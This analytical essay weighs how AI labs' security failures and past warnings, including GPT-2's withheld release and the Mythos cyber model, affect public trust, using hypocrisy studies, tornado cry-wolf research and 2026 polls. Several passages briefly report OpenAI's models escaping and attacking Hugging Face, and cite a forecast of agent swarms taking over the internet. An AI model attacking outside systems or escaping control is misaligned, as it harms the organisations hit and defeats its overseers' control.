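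Support for his policies fell much less than his credibility did. On a five-point scale, it was about 0.2 points lower when he had the large house. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the gap was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. As a share of each scale's full range, credibility fell by 22% (0.44 on a scale 2 points wide) and policy support by 5% (0.2 on a scale 4 points wide).

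Attari and colleagues emphasize a different result. Of the 34 participants who found the researcher least credible and were asked about a carbon tax, 26 opposed it. Of the 81 who found him most credible, 69 supported it. But people who dislike carbon taxes may well rate anyone who recommends one as less credible, regardless of the size of his house. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* similarly argues that people often make accusations of hypocrisy to dismiss a message they find threatening. The 0.2-point gap is a safer guide to cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned to read about the large house.

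The comparison closely fits one kind of behaviour by the labs. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down, and both companies went on building. Their defenders can argue that a rule binding everybody is different from stopping alone while competitors carry on. The researcher's audience penalised him even though he could have made the same argument, since a carbon tax would have raised everyone's bills, including his.

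The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a messenger's hypocrisy affects belief in the danger itself. The survey did ask whether climate change was happening, but Attari and colleagues used the answers to explain differences in credibility, so the answers don't show whether a messenger's large house makes people doubt global warming. The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. They answered moments after reading about the hypocrisy, and no one tested whether their reactions lasted a week.

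In a second study, of 1,772 people, the researcher who had already reformed was about as credible as someone who had always been frugal. Even a partial reform was enough, such as installing efficient light bulbs and lowering the thermostat. People seemed to judge him mostly by his present conduct. But light bulbs are simple and visible, and outsiders can't easily see whether a lab has fixed its security.

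### When the messenger hardly mattered

In other experiments, changing the messenger made almost no difference. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text saying that AI saves energy, others read one saying that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Each text was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet reporting on scientists' work.

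Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from the scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news outlet. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. They cite an earlier home-heating experiment by Hafner and others that varied the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness and also found that only the content of the message mattered.

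This does not contradict the climate study. Brodeur and colleagues changed the messenger's job, and most people have no particular reason to think a scientist or a reporter is lying about electricity. Attari and colleagues told participants something discreditable about one man. Brodeur and colleagues also measured beliefs and policy preferences, not what participants thought of the messenger. The climate researcher's conduct had a small effect on those outcomes too. The negative text did lower participants' view of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, so a few alarming sentences from a respectable source can change beliefs beyond the one they address.

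*Does the Source of a Warning Matter* (Horne, 2025) examines whether people distrust a warning because of who gives it. Horne showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter four true and four false social media posts each. Some participants saw the false posts with a warning label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of label reduced trust in the false posts by similar amounts.

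Horne expressed the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The effects ranged from 0.27 for the platform's label to 0.43 for the AI tool's. If you picked at random one person who had seen the platform's labels and one who had seen none, the first would trust the false posts less about 58% of the time. For the AI tool's labels, it would be about 62%. A label with no effect would give 50%.

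The effects behind these averages varied with participants' trust in institutions, which matters for the labs. Before the experiment, Horne asked participants about the ability, benevolence and integrity of news organisations and social media platforms, using questions adapted from Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. The platform's own label had no statistically significant effect on people who distrusted social media platforms or on those who distrusted news organisations. Among those who distrusted news organisations, labels from fact-checkers and other users also had less than half the effect of the AI tool's label (about 0.2 against 0.47). People who distrusted the institutions gave less weight to their warnings, but many would still listen to a source they saw as separate.

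If a security failure turned a trusting person into a distrusting one, Horne's results suggest that the lab's next warning might have little effect on them. But his distrustful participants already felt that way before the study, and people who distrust institutions probably differ from others in many ways. His warnings were also about facts that a fact-checker had already settled. Participants could partly judge for themselves whether a post sounded plausible, and the posts that people found more believable without labels were still more believable with them. People can't check Amodei's forecast in the same way, so his reputation should matter more. Siegrist's (2021) review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, found that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, and that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause.

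### Lapses and choices

The climate researcher chose his large house, and most of the characters in Jordan and colleagues' stories also misbehaved on purpose. A company that puts a file in the wrong place is more like a researcher whose boiler ran all winter because of a fault he had not noticed. His audience might think him careless and doubt what Mayer and colleagues call his ability, but he did not knowingly go against his own advice, which would raise doubts about his integrity. The penalties for hypocrisy in these experiments are therefore probably larger than the loss of trust a lab would face after an ordinary leak.

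Most of the incidents were unintended. Anthropic did not mean to expose its plans for Mythos or the source code of Claude Code, or to connect its hacking tests to the internet, and OpenAI did not deliberately let the worm in. AISI did connect its tests to the internet deliberately, but it is a government body with no product to sell.

OpenAI's silence about the 2023 theft is the clearest example of a lab's deliberate choice, because its executives knew about the theft and decided not to tell the public. OpenAI also chose to set limits on the Hugging Face investigation and to leave the agents' prompt out of its own report. It may have had good reasons, but an audience that already suspected a cover-up would hold both choices against it.

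Speed is also a choice, though a less obvious one. Haste played a part in Anthropic's flawed training environments and in its July review, which missed a break-in. People at the company had some control over how much checking to do, even though no one wanted an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that the industry is moving too fast, so haste is the part of their conduct most like the researcher's large house.

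Anthropic openly chose to share Mythos with selected companies, but a private chat group got in through a security lapse. Calling the company hypocritical therefore depends on inferring from its loose security that it doesn't really fear the risks it warns about. People who already thought the warning was advertising will easily infer this, while admirers will attribute the breach to a stolen clue and a lucky guess.

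A repeated lapse can also look like a choice if the company knew about the earlier one, as with the Claude Code leak and the second escape by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's four break-ins are different because they all happened before the company knew about any of them. They are evidence of poor monitoring, not of an ignored warning.

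## Do warnings that seem exaggerated weaken the next one?

False alarms and security failures can each happen without the other, though commentary on the AI labs often treats them as one fault. A false alarm is a warning that no harm follows, and a security failure is a lapse by whoever gave the warning. A lab with perfect security could spend ten years predicting disasters that never arrive. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a security failure by OpenAI, but it was the opposite of a false alarm because the labs had warned about losing control of AI.

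People may respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who falsely shouted for help so often that nobody came when there was a wolf. The boy was lying, but honest forecasters can also raise false alarms, and listeners often can't tell the difference. Critics have accused safety-focused labs of crying wolf, particularly over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Mythos in 2026.

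### The model that OpenAI held back

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, including a convincing news story about English-speaking unicorns. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full one.

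OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The phrase "too dangerous" came from headlines such as Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" and does not appear in the announcement.

Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI", saying that the company did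 good work, prevented anyone from replicating it and got to talk about saving the world.

Most of this criticism was about OpenAI rather than the danger. In a blog post that Zeus News reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton mocked the "puffy press release" and thought that any of dozens of labs could have produced the same advance within a month or two. But he agreed that software able to fabricate realistic text posed risks to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a model to write fake product reviews. He trusted OpenAI less but still believed the general warning. Lowe (2019), a former OpenAI intern who was friendlier to the lab, came to a similar conclusion in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He could not rule out that OpenAI wanted publicity, but thought its concerns deserved a serious hearing even if it did. He worried that students who saw famous researchers joking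 about the decision would learn to dismiss the whole subject.

OpenAI then released a version of GPT-2 about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the size in August, and the full model in November, while outside partners studied possible misuse. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen which of the model's articles to show. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Yet when OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of every threat.

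By then, withholding the model no longer served much purpose. Howard had estimated in February that another organisation could copy it for about $100,000, though probably not for at least a couple of months. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had copied it. Howard had also pointed out that the most likely abuser, a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, could easily afford this, while many of the small organisations that might build defences could not.

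Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the staged release for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and thought it worth repeating. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), two outsiders were less sure. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, thought withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

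As a warning about GPT-2 itself, the announcement looks like a false alarm, although OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible. It looks better as a warning about where the technology was going. OpenAI expected such concerns to grow over time, and by late 2025 Chinese state hackers were using a much stronger language model to automate most of the work in their attacks. (OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses included phishing but not that.)

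### How dangerous was Mythos?

Anthropic's claim about Mythos in April 2026 was much bolder than OpenAI's about GPT-2, and came with more evidence. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the industry "rolled its eyes" in 2019, but points to the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic described a leap in the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, its programme for the selected organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

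Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", a charge researchers had made against OpenAI seven years earlier. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that nobody knew under what conditions it had found the flaws or how much people had helped. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* noted that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 serious flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a large improvement but hardly a new kind of ability. Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

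The first outside tests did not settle the matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gain in simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints that his video about the model had been alarmist, and put himself at "50/50".

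Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the most thorough attempt to answer the question in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It examined the two skills separately and reached a firm conclusion about only one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploit writing into a single index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the models equal because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

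The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos. Mythos then found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false reports and better judged which flaws were serious.

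Epoch AI still rejected the idea that the danger was only hype. It argued that if everyone had access to such a model, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The evidence for Anthropic's warning was therefore good on exploiting flaws but uncertain on finding them. Newport's objection also counts more against Anthropic than against the claim that the danger is real. If earlier models could already find hundreds of serious flaws, Anthropic overstated how new the threat was, but the threat had arrived before most people noticed.

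The unauthorised access to Mythos was serious only if the model was dangerous, so a critic can't consistently claim both that Anthropic greatly exaggerated the danger and that the breach was very serious. Readers who only vaguely remember the two stories may still think worse of Anthropic for both.

In June, about two months after the warning, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of having "played the media like a fiddle" and reminded readers of GPT-2. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, so releasing a similar model later with safeguards did not contradict its warning. But two months is a short time to make a dangerous model safe enough to sell, and someone who doubts the safeguards will reasonably suspect that either the warning or the release was a mistake.

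Marcus had some grounds for linking the episodes, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both signed the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. Sceptics could readily compare Mythos to GPT-2, but the European Central Bank still warned banks about Mythos and the White House still intervened. Nobody has measured whether members of the public who remembered GPT-2 were less worried by Mythos.

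### What tornado warnings show

Research on weather warnings gives a better idea of how people respond to repeated false alarms. Tornado warnings in the United States are especially useful to study because there are many of them and the National Weather Service checks what happened after each one. A warning counts as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warning period. Nationally, the false alarm ratio, or the share of warnings that are false alarms, is about 75%.

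Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence of a cry-wolf effect. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other factors. They estimated that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They also calculated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. The study measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than what people say they would do. But the data don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis didn't account for.

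Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked residents directly and did not find the expected drop. In the summer of 2016, they ran four surveys across twelve southeastern states, with 4,162 participants in total. Participants estimated on average that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. For roughly 30% of participants, every warning in their county over the previous five years had been false. Participants' beliefs about their county's record had almost no correlation with the actual record (r was about 0.01).

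The true ratio also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies after an earlier warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point increase in the ratio they perceived. Lim and colleagues found this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% of participants agreed that they would be more likely to listen next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. They mainly felt relief and gratitude on learning that no tornado had come.

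People tend to make their own behaviour sound sensible, so these answers probably understate the cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite other surveys that disagree with theirs. In one, by Trainor and others, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. They also cite Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. The finding about missed tornadoes is relevant to the labs because OpenAI missed its own models' attack on Hugging Face.

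*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoided the problems of surveys by using an experiment. In it, 354 University of Washington students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer program advised the students, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary.

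Salting is worthwhile when its cost is less than the expected penalty, which here means:

1,000 < p × 5,000, or p > 0.2

where p is the probability of freezing. An ideal adviser therefore recommends salt whenever that probability is above 20%, and will often be wrong. In the experiment, such an adviser recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. Another group had an adviser that recommended salting 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the participants who saw the nine extra false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate in size.

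Cutting the false alarm ratio slightly below 64% made no significant difference. Cutting it further made decisions worse, probably because the adviser then failed to warn of some cold nights. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms did. A participant who knows that the chance of freezing is 25% has no reason to feel misled by a mild night.

The studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists but is weaker than the fable implies, since people keep responding to warnings that are usually wrong. They may be less patient with AI labs, because nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe of the sort the labs describe, whereas people in tornado country have seen what tornadoes do.

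### Why AI warnings are harder to score

When the harm in a warning doesn't happen, how much trust the warner should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a lab says that a new kind of model has a 10% chance of causing a serious attack within a year. A listener thinks it equally likely that the lab is right and that it is exaggerating a true chance of 1%. A year without an attack has a 90% chance if the lab is right and a 99% chance if it is exaggerating, so after one such year her belief that the lab is right should fall only from 50% to about 48%. After ten separate warnings of this kind, all followed by quiet years, it should be about 28%.

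If a lab had put the chance of harm within a year at 90%, one year without harm would reduce a reader's belief that it was right from 50% to about 9%. A lab's reputation may suffer nearly as much if the public remembers its warning as "too dangerous to release", even if the lab expressed uncertainty at the time, as OpenAI did in 2019.

The example assumes that everyone can agree whether an attack happened and whether it was the one the lab meant, which is rarely true of AI warnings. The National Weather Service defines a false alarm, yet Trainor and others found that the public used many definitions of its own for tornado warnings. Some people counted any forecast that was wrong in some detail, and others counted warnings when their own property had not been at risk. No equivalent body decides which AI warnings were false alarms. Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents has a date, but he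 said only that a swarm might be able to take over the internet. If none has done so by September 2027, critics will call the forecast a false alarm, and his defenders can reply that he was describing an ability, which a swarm can have without using.

Warnings about AI are also too few and too varied to make a useful record. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had an average of about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, all about the same hazard. GPT-2 and Mythos came seven years apart, from different companies, and the main fear was fake text for GPT-2 and hacking for Mythos. It makes sense to group the two warnings when judging the people who gave them, but one is weak evidence about the danger described in the other.

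Precautions make it even harder to judge whether past warnings were exaggerated. Taking shelter doesn't change a tornado's path, so forecasters can check a warning whether or not anyone obeyed it. An AI warning is often meant to prevent the harm itself. Project Glasswing gave software makers time to fix flaws before attackers had a model like Mythos. If the feared wave of attacks never comes, Anthropic can credit the repairs, Marcus can say the danger was never there, and the absence of attacks will fit both explanations. Researchers could still test part of the claim by giving older models the same code and budget as Mythos and counting how many of the flaws it found they also find. This would show how much of the danger was new, but not how many attacks the repairs had prevented.

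## What do polls show about trust in the labs and belief in their warnings?

Research on tornado warnings and hypothetical climate researchers gives only indirect evidence of how people respond to AI labs. In 2026, American pollsters asked about AI directly, but most asked about either the companies or the danger, not both. By late September, about three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about as many were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Both figures were measured after a summer of break-ins, but distrust was widespread before the first incident of 2026 became public, and the polls can't show how much the failures added to it.

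### Trust in the companies

In the largest survey from before the incidents, YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 or over for Anthropic (2026) between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this result, and the margin of error was ±0.6 points, so sampling error is not a concern either.

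A figure that low can't fall much further. If a fifth of the people who trusted the labs stopped trusting them after a break-in, the figure would drop from 15% to 12%, and two ordinary polls of about 1,000 people each could easily miss a change of three points.

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans since 2023 how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Respondents may have been thinking of banks or employers rather than AI labs. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, while the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear of unemployment explains their drop in trust at least as well as a leak of Claude Code's source code does.

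Anthropic still came 15th in the reputation ranking that Axios and the Harris Poll published in May, after the Claude Code leak and the Mythos breach, though some people may have answered before the breach became public. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That stand may have won it enough admirers to make up for the security failures, or the failures may have made little impression, and a single ranking can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI came 68th two months before it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain its low rank.

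In August, after that admission, Generation Lab surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34 for the broadcaster CNBC. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Altman, and a similar share distrusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. If the summer's break-ins had driven these answers, Altman would probably have been the least trusted, because OpenAI's models did the most notorious damage. Some respondents may also have said they didn't trust Amodei because they had barely heard of him.

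Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of scepticism about large institutions. His company's survey partly supports this, since the federal government did only five points better than the AI companies. But independent experts did nearly three times as well, so the public is still willing to trust some sources on AI.

The strongest evidence of distrust after the summer is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none.

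This question has no earlier result to compare with. In March, for the spring edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll instead asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. These figures don't show that distrust rose from 47% to 74% over the summer, because the March question gave people an easy way to withhold judgement. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything, so unfamiliarity with AI probably explains much of the public's apparent patience in March.

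### Belief in the danger

Many voters already thought AI was likely to cause human extinction before any lab disclosed that its models had broken into another organisation. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and still ranked two other issues higher. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with the magazine's editor, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more.

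A poll commissioned by Politico comes closest to asking whether people believe the warnings. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for it between September 13 and 15, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That adds up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two thirds. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

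About half of the same respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. At least for warnings of extinction, then, it is common to see them as marketing, but about twice as many people think the leaders are sincere.

Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll answers don't show this, because a person could think Amodei is sincere but mistaken, or could have feared AI long before he spoke. When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

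Theusch appears in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll covered 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers are better evidence of support for action than of belief in the warnings. People can want AI kept under control while thinking an escape unlikely, just as they want airlines to inspect their planes without expecting a crash.

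The other September polls found similar results. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, 52% still worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, the kind of harm the Mythos breach might have allowed, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so.

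Much of the apparent rise in belief, from 27% in June to 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of the month, comes from differences in question wording, so it is weak evidence that the incidents caused a panic. The 27% in The Argument's poll called extinction likely. Politico's 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's 73% were at least somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen. The closest match to "likely" is probably the 37% in Politico's poll who called the risk significant or almost certain. Belief may have risen by about ten points over the summer, but the comparison is inexact because registered voters differ from all adults and "significant" doesn't mean the same thing as "likely".

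### The two answers side by side

The table puts the polls in order and shows which failures were already public. A dash means that the poll offers no comparable figure.

| Interviews | Failures in the news by then | Poll and sample | Trust in the companies | Belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–Dec 11, 2025 | None of the 2026 incidents | Anthropic; 51,993 people aged 16 or over | 15% trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | More people fear criminal use than AI "going rogue" |
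| Mar 19–23, 2026 | Claude Code leak still to come | Quinnipiac University Poll; 1,397 adults | 47% say those leading AI do not represent their interests | 80% concerned about AI in general |
| Published in May | Claude Code leak, Mythos breach | Axios and Harris | Anthropic 15th, OpenAI 68th | – |
| May 29–June 3 | Also the worm at OpenAI | The Argument; 3,008 registered voters | – | 27% think extinction from AI likely |
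| Annual, 2026 | Compares whole years | Gallup and Bentley University | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 39% say AI does more harm than good |
| August | Also Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three cases | CNBC and Generation Lab, in The News International; ages 18 to 34 | More than 75% distrust Amodei, about 70% Altman | – |
| Sept 13–15 | Also Anthropic's fourth case | Politico, in The Express Tribune; 2,064 adults | About half call the leaders' warnings sincere, 26% marketing | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
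| Published Sept 18 | The same | CBS News | – | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| Sept 24–28 | The same | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders; 2,140 adults | – | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Published Sept 30 | The same | Quinnipiac University Poll; adults | 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders | 73% concerned about human survival |

Quinnipiac's September survey is the most useful of these, because the same people answered both questions. If 74% distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned about survival, the two groups must overlap by at least

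74 + 73 − 100 = 47%.

At least 47% of Americans, then, distrust the people who run AI companies and also worry that AI could threaten human survival, as the imaginary newspaper reader did after the break-in. Distrust of the labs therefore does not generally make people dismiss the danger. This does not show that they believe the labs' warnings, since some may fear AI because they distrust the people building it.

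In that survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% of Americans both distrust the leaders and support such a requirement. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

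People who expect AI to do more harm are also more likely to want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from early spring, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect, a group of only 84 people.

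### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

Polls can show a change in opinion only by repeating a question, and few questions about AI were repeated within 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the summer edition of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could also track changes in individuals' views. The Claude Code leak, the Mythos announcement and the Mythos breach all happened between the two rounds. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

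Quinnipiac's two polls span nearly all of the incidents, from late March to late September. In both, Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

Each poll has its own sampling error, so the margin on a change between two separate polls is larger than the margin on either:

margin of the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two polls' margins of error. Quinnipiac's March margin was ±3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin on the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about ±4.7 points. The last column of the next table gives the range of true changes consistent with the data. The Quinnipiac ranges use this calculation, and the rest use Annenberg's own.

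| Question | First poll | Second poll | Change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Oppose new data centres in the respondent's area (Annenberg) | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |
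| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 53% | −2 | −6.7 to +2.7 |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. Views of AI's effect on the country or on daily life did not become detectably more negative, and if anything they softened slightly. Among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, the share expecting a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. The survey detected a 12-point change in views of data centres, so it would surely have detected a change of that size in views of AI, but it could have missed one of two or three points.

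People did not report hearing more about AI after the spring's events, either, so the Mythos affair evidently made little impression on most of them. The share who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second, and the share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%.

The big shift in Quinnipiac's figures came before nearly all of the 2026 incidents became public, so those incidents can't have caused it. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The trend is older still, and The News International cites Pew Research figures in which more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

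Annenberg did not ask about extinction or about trust in AI companies, and none of its repeated questions is an exact substitute. A person can enjoy using a chatbot in daily life while fearing that its successors might threaten human survival. The item closest to a security failure, AI's effect on personal privacy and data security, drew the most negative answers of the 13 areas covered, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. But Annenberg asked about it only in June and July, so nobody can tell whether the leaks raised the negative share.

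### Why the polls can't isolate a security failure

Politico's September poll cannot separate the effect of the summer's security failures from that of new warnings from inside the labs. In the days before interviews began, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction and Amodei called for a slowdown. If belief in the labs' warnings rose, either the failures or the new warnings could have raised it. The two might also have partly cancelled out, since the failures might reduce trust in the warnings while the warnings increased fear.

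Fear of job losses is a steadier influence on public opinion of the labs. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the top fear in every state, and 64% of respondents worried about it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Axios reports that AI executives' own predictions of disruption are adding to this fear. That gives people a reason to dislike a lab for its warnings even if its security never fails.

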